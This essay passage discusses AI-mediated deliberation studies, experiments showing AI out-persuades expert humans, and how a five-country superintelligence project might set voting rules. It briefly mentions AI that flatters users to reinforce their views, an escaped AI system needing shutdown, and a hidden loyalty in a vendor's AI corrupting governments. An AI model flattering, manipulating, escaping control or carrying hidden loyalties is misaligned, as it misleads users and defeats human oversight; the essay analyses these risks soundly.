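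AI might let far more people take part. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,700 participants in the United Kingdom. Small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions. One language model drafted statements that the group might share, and another predicted how much each member would like them. Participants criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional.

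*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after AI mediation, and that they approved more of the statements the system had revised in response to criticism. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly fairly, but the revised ones gave minority opinions too much weight.

These results are promising for small groups discussing familiar questions, but agreeing on the future of the galaxy is much harder than agreeing on a paragraph about taxes. Volpe, whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, also objects that a system built to find consensus may undermine deliberation. It might learn to produce statements so vague that people can approve them without agreeing about anything.

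Attention is another limit. Reading a million one-minute comments would take one person nearly two years without sleep. AI can summarise the comments, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would save time, but if a woman's representative changes position in a debate she didn't follow, it is doubtful that she has reflected on anything.

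### When persuasion spoils reflection

Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and philosophy, worries that AI could fill the debate with arguments designed to persuade. Suppose a man gets a moving essay from a friend about what humanity should do with the stars. He can't tell whether she worked out the ideas herself or an AI wrote it to persuade him. Reading such essays may corrupt his values, but if he refuses to read them, he can no longer discuss philosophy with other people.

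Another researcher replied that the man's own AI could warn him that the essay was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that people can fall for bad counterarguments too, so the man would only be choosing which AI persuades him. The researcher still expected most people to avoid fixing their beliefs permanently, and thought it was far more valuable to work on making AI do what its users intend. Dai thought people might ask AI to strengthen their faith in a cause because their friends would admire them for it.

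Recent experiments make the worry more concrete. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion contest. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

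The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Persuading people with information isn't necessarily corrupting, because the information may be true and relevant. But people can't check dozens of claims in one conversation, and an AI that can argue for almost anything will be as useful to liars as to honest people.

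An assembly could limit how fast and how much its AI writes. This would remove much of the advantage inside the meeting, but the limits wouldn't apply to the AI on members' phones at home. The danger also doesn't require a skilled propagandist. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI that flatters its users could subtly reinforce the political and ethical views they already hold. He has suggested that an independent agency could rate AI models on whether they help people form accurate beliefs. Such an agency would be useful, but a government might be tempted to capture it.

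### Who keeps the choices open

Each of these arrangements has to outlast people who want to end it. An assembly needs protection from a president who dislikes its conclusions, and a ban on settling space needs someone who can stop ships from leaving. Anyone strong enough to enforce these arrangements might also be strong enough to take over. *The Precipice* suggests making the most important commitments very hard to change but not impossible, like a constitution. That helps with future majorities who change their minds, but it doesn't stop an enforcer who ignores the commitments.

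The obvious remedy is to divide the guardian's power. MacAskill admitted to Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between his support for dispersed power and his work on an international project to build superintelligence. He argues that any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together, and that each of the five would want the project's AI to refuse to help the others' leaders stage a coup.

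Suppose five countries each have an independent 10% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant, and the treaty sets how many of them must agree before anyone can use the project's power.

| Countries that must agree | Chance that tyrants can use the power without the others | Chance that tyrants can stop the others from using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
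| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out tyranny, but a single bad government could prevent the project from stopping a dangerous launch or shutting down an AI system that has escaped. A simple majority keeps both risks below 1%. Someone who most fears losing human control should want to require fewer countries to agree than someone who most fears a dictator, so people who disagree about which aim matters more will also disagree about the voting rule.

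The low figures also depend on the countries failing independently. If all five buy their AI from the same company, a hidden loyalty in its systems could corrupt every government at once.
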